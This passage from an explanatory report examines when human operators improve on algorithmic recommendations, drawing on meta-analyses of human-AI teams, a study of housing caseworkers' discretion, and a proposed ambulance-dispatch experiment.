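Whether override improves the joint decision depends on how good the policy already is. Suppose a share $p$ of its recommendations are right. An operator replaces a share $c$ of the wrong ones with the right decision, and mistakenly rejects a share $f$ of the right ones. The share of correct decisions is then

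$$p(1-f) + (1-p)\,c$$

This is higher than $p$ only if $(1-p)\,c > p f$. Take an operator who catches half the errors and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good recommendations. With a policy that is right 60% of the time, the operator raises the share of correct decisions to 74%. With a policy that is right 90% of the time, the same operator lowers it to 86%. (Counting errors equally is a simplification, since catching one disastrous recommendation could be worth many small mistakes.)

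*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with an AI usually did better than either alone if the people were more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone if the AI was more accurate. In one set of experiments the paper describes, an AI identified birds correctly 73% of the time and people did so 81% of the time, but together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time and people were right 55% of the time. Together they reached 69%, so people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

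The researchers' explanation is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI, so they rely on it too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October 2026 for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The table gives average differences in standard deviations:

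| Human-AI combination compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 analysis, showing people an explanation made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though the paper doesn't report that they helped people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. Studies that used explanations may also have differed in other ways from those that didn't. The 2026 analysis leaves out simple predictive models, and an explanation from a generative model can contain part of the answer, so the finding may not apply to a dispatch policy.

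Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of the two did better when each handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, almost all the systems had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned separate parts in advance. An ambulance service could let a policy choose waiting positions while dispatchers enter closed roads and other local facts, instead of asking dispatchers to review every choice the policy makes.

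### What caseworkers' discretion adds

The best reason to expect an operator to improve on a good policy is that the operator may know local facts the policy doesn't account for. Housing caseworkers should know many such facts because they meet applicants in person. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) studied how caseworkers in St. Louis assigned help to homeless households between 2007 and 2014, when they had no explicit formula for setting priorities.

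The researchers trained decision trees with at most four levels to predict the caseworkers' decisions from 34 recorded facts, such as age, income and calls to a hotline. They treated these trees as the caseworkers' usual rule and any departure from them as discretion. About a quarter of the decisions (3,065 of 12,546) departed from the rule.

Two groups of households whose housing differed from the trees' predictions were the most informative. The trees predicted emergency shelter for 688 households that received transitional housing, which is more intensive and generally does more to keep people from becoming homeless again. Another 749 households received emergency shelter when the trees had predicted transitional housing. The researchers estimated how much transitional housing would reduce each household's chance of returning to homelessness, then compared each group with 1,000 random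 groups of the same size, drawn from households with the same prediction.

| Departure from the usual rule | Households | Estimated benefit of transitional housing |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter to transitional housing | 688 | Clearly higher than in the random groups |
| Transitional housing to shelter | 749 | About the same as in the random groups |

Caseworkers therefore seem to have been good at choosing whom to move up. Pokharel and colleagues also treat the second result as a success, because moving people down did no unusual harm. But skilled caseworkers would presumably have moved down the households with the least to lose, and these households lost about as much as randomly chosen households would have. The comparisons also don't show whether the two kinds of departure together reduced homelessness.

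In both groups, the households were less vulnerable on average than others with the same prediction. Caseworkers mostly kept to the usual rule for the most vulnerable people.

It is less clear that any of this discretion reflects knowledge missing from the records. XGBoost, the black-box method from the kidney study, predicted the caseworkers' decisions much better than the short trees did. For shelter, the chance that a model gave a higher score to a household that received the service than to one that didn't was 0.76 with the short trees and 0.95 with XGBoost. For transitional housing, it rose from 0.87 to 0.94. Much of what the study counts as discretion must therefore follow regular patterns in the recorded facts, and a longer rule could copy it. Some departures from the short trees may only mean that no place was free that day.

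The estimated benefits also come from recorded facts, so they miss the value of anything a caseworker noticed but didn't write down. The study therefore shows that caseworkers improved on a very short rule in one respect, but it can't show how much they would improve on a better one.

These caseworkers also had no recommendation to override. Pokharel and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kawakami and colleagues of child welfare workers who did have recommendations, from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The workers used what they knew about a family to make up for the tool's limits, but pressure from their organisation sometimes led them to follow it against their own judgement. An agency that discourages workers from disagreeing with a policy's recommendations could lose the overrides it most needs, even if the policy is easy to read.

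### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments compares a deep multi-agent policy with a readable one in a real allocation task, and no published experiment appears to do so. The Hanabi study had a deep policy and a rule-based one, but participants could read neither. The Overcooked study had a readable tree and a neural network, but the tree performed worse.

A fairer test would compare a decision tree and a neural network that achieve similar response times in simulation, and show the tree to only half of the dispatchers who receive its recommendations. Some recommendations should be wrong for reasons a dispatcher could know, such as a closed bridge, and others should look odd but be right. The researchers could then count correct overrides and measure how long callers wait, instead of asking dispatchers which policy they prefer.

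The test would also have to fit the way dispatchers work. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) reports observations at a dispatch hub for critical-care teams, where staff make three main decisions as calls come in. It identifies the first as the most promising place for unobtrusive AI help, but the researchers haven't yet tested a tool with dispatchers.
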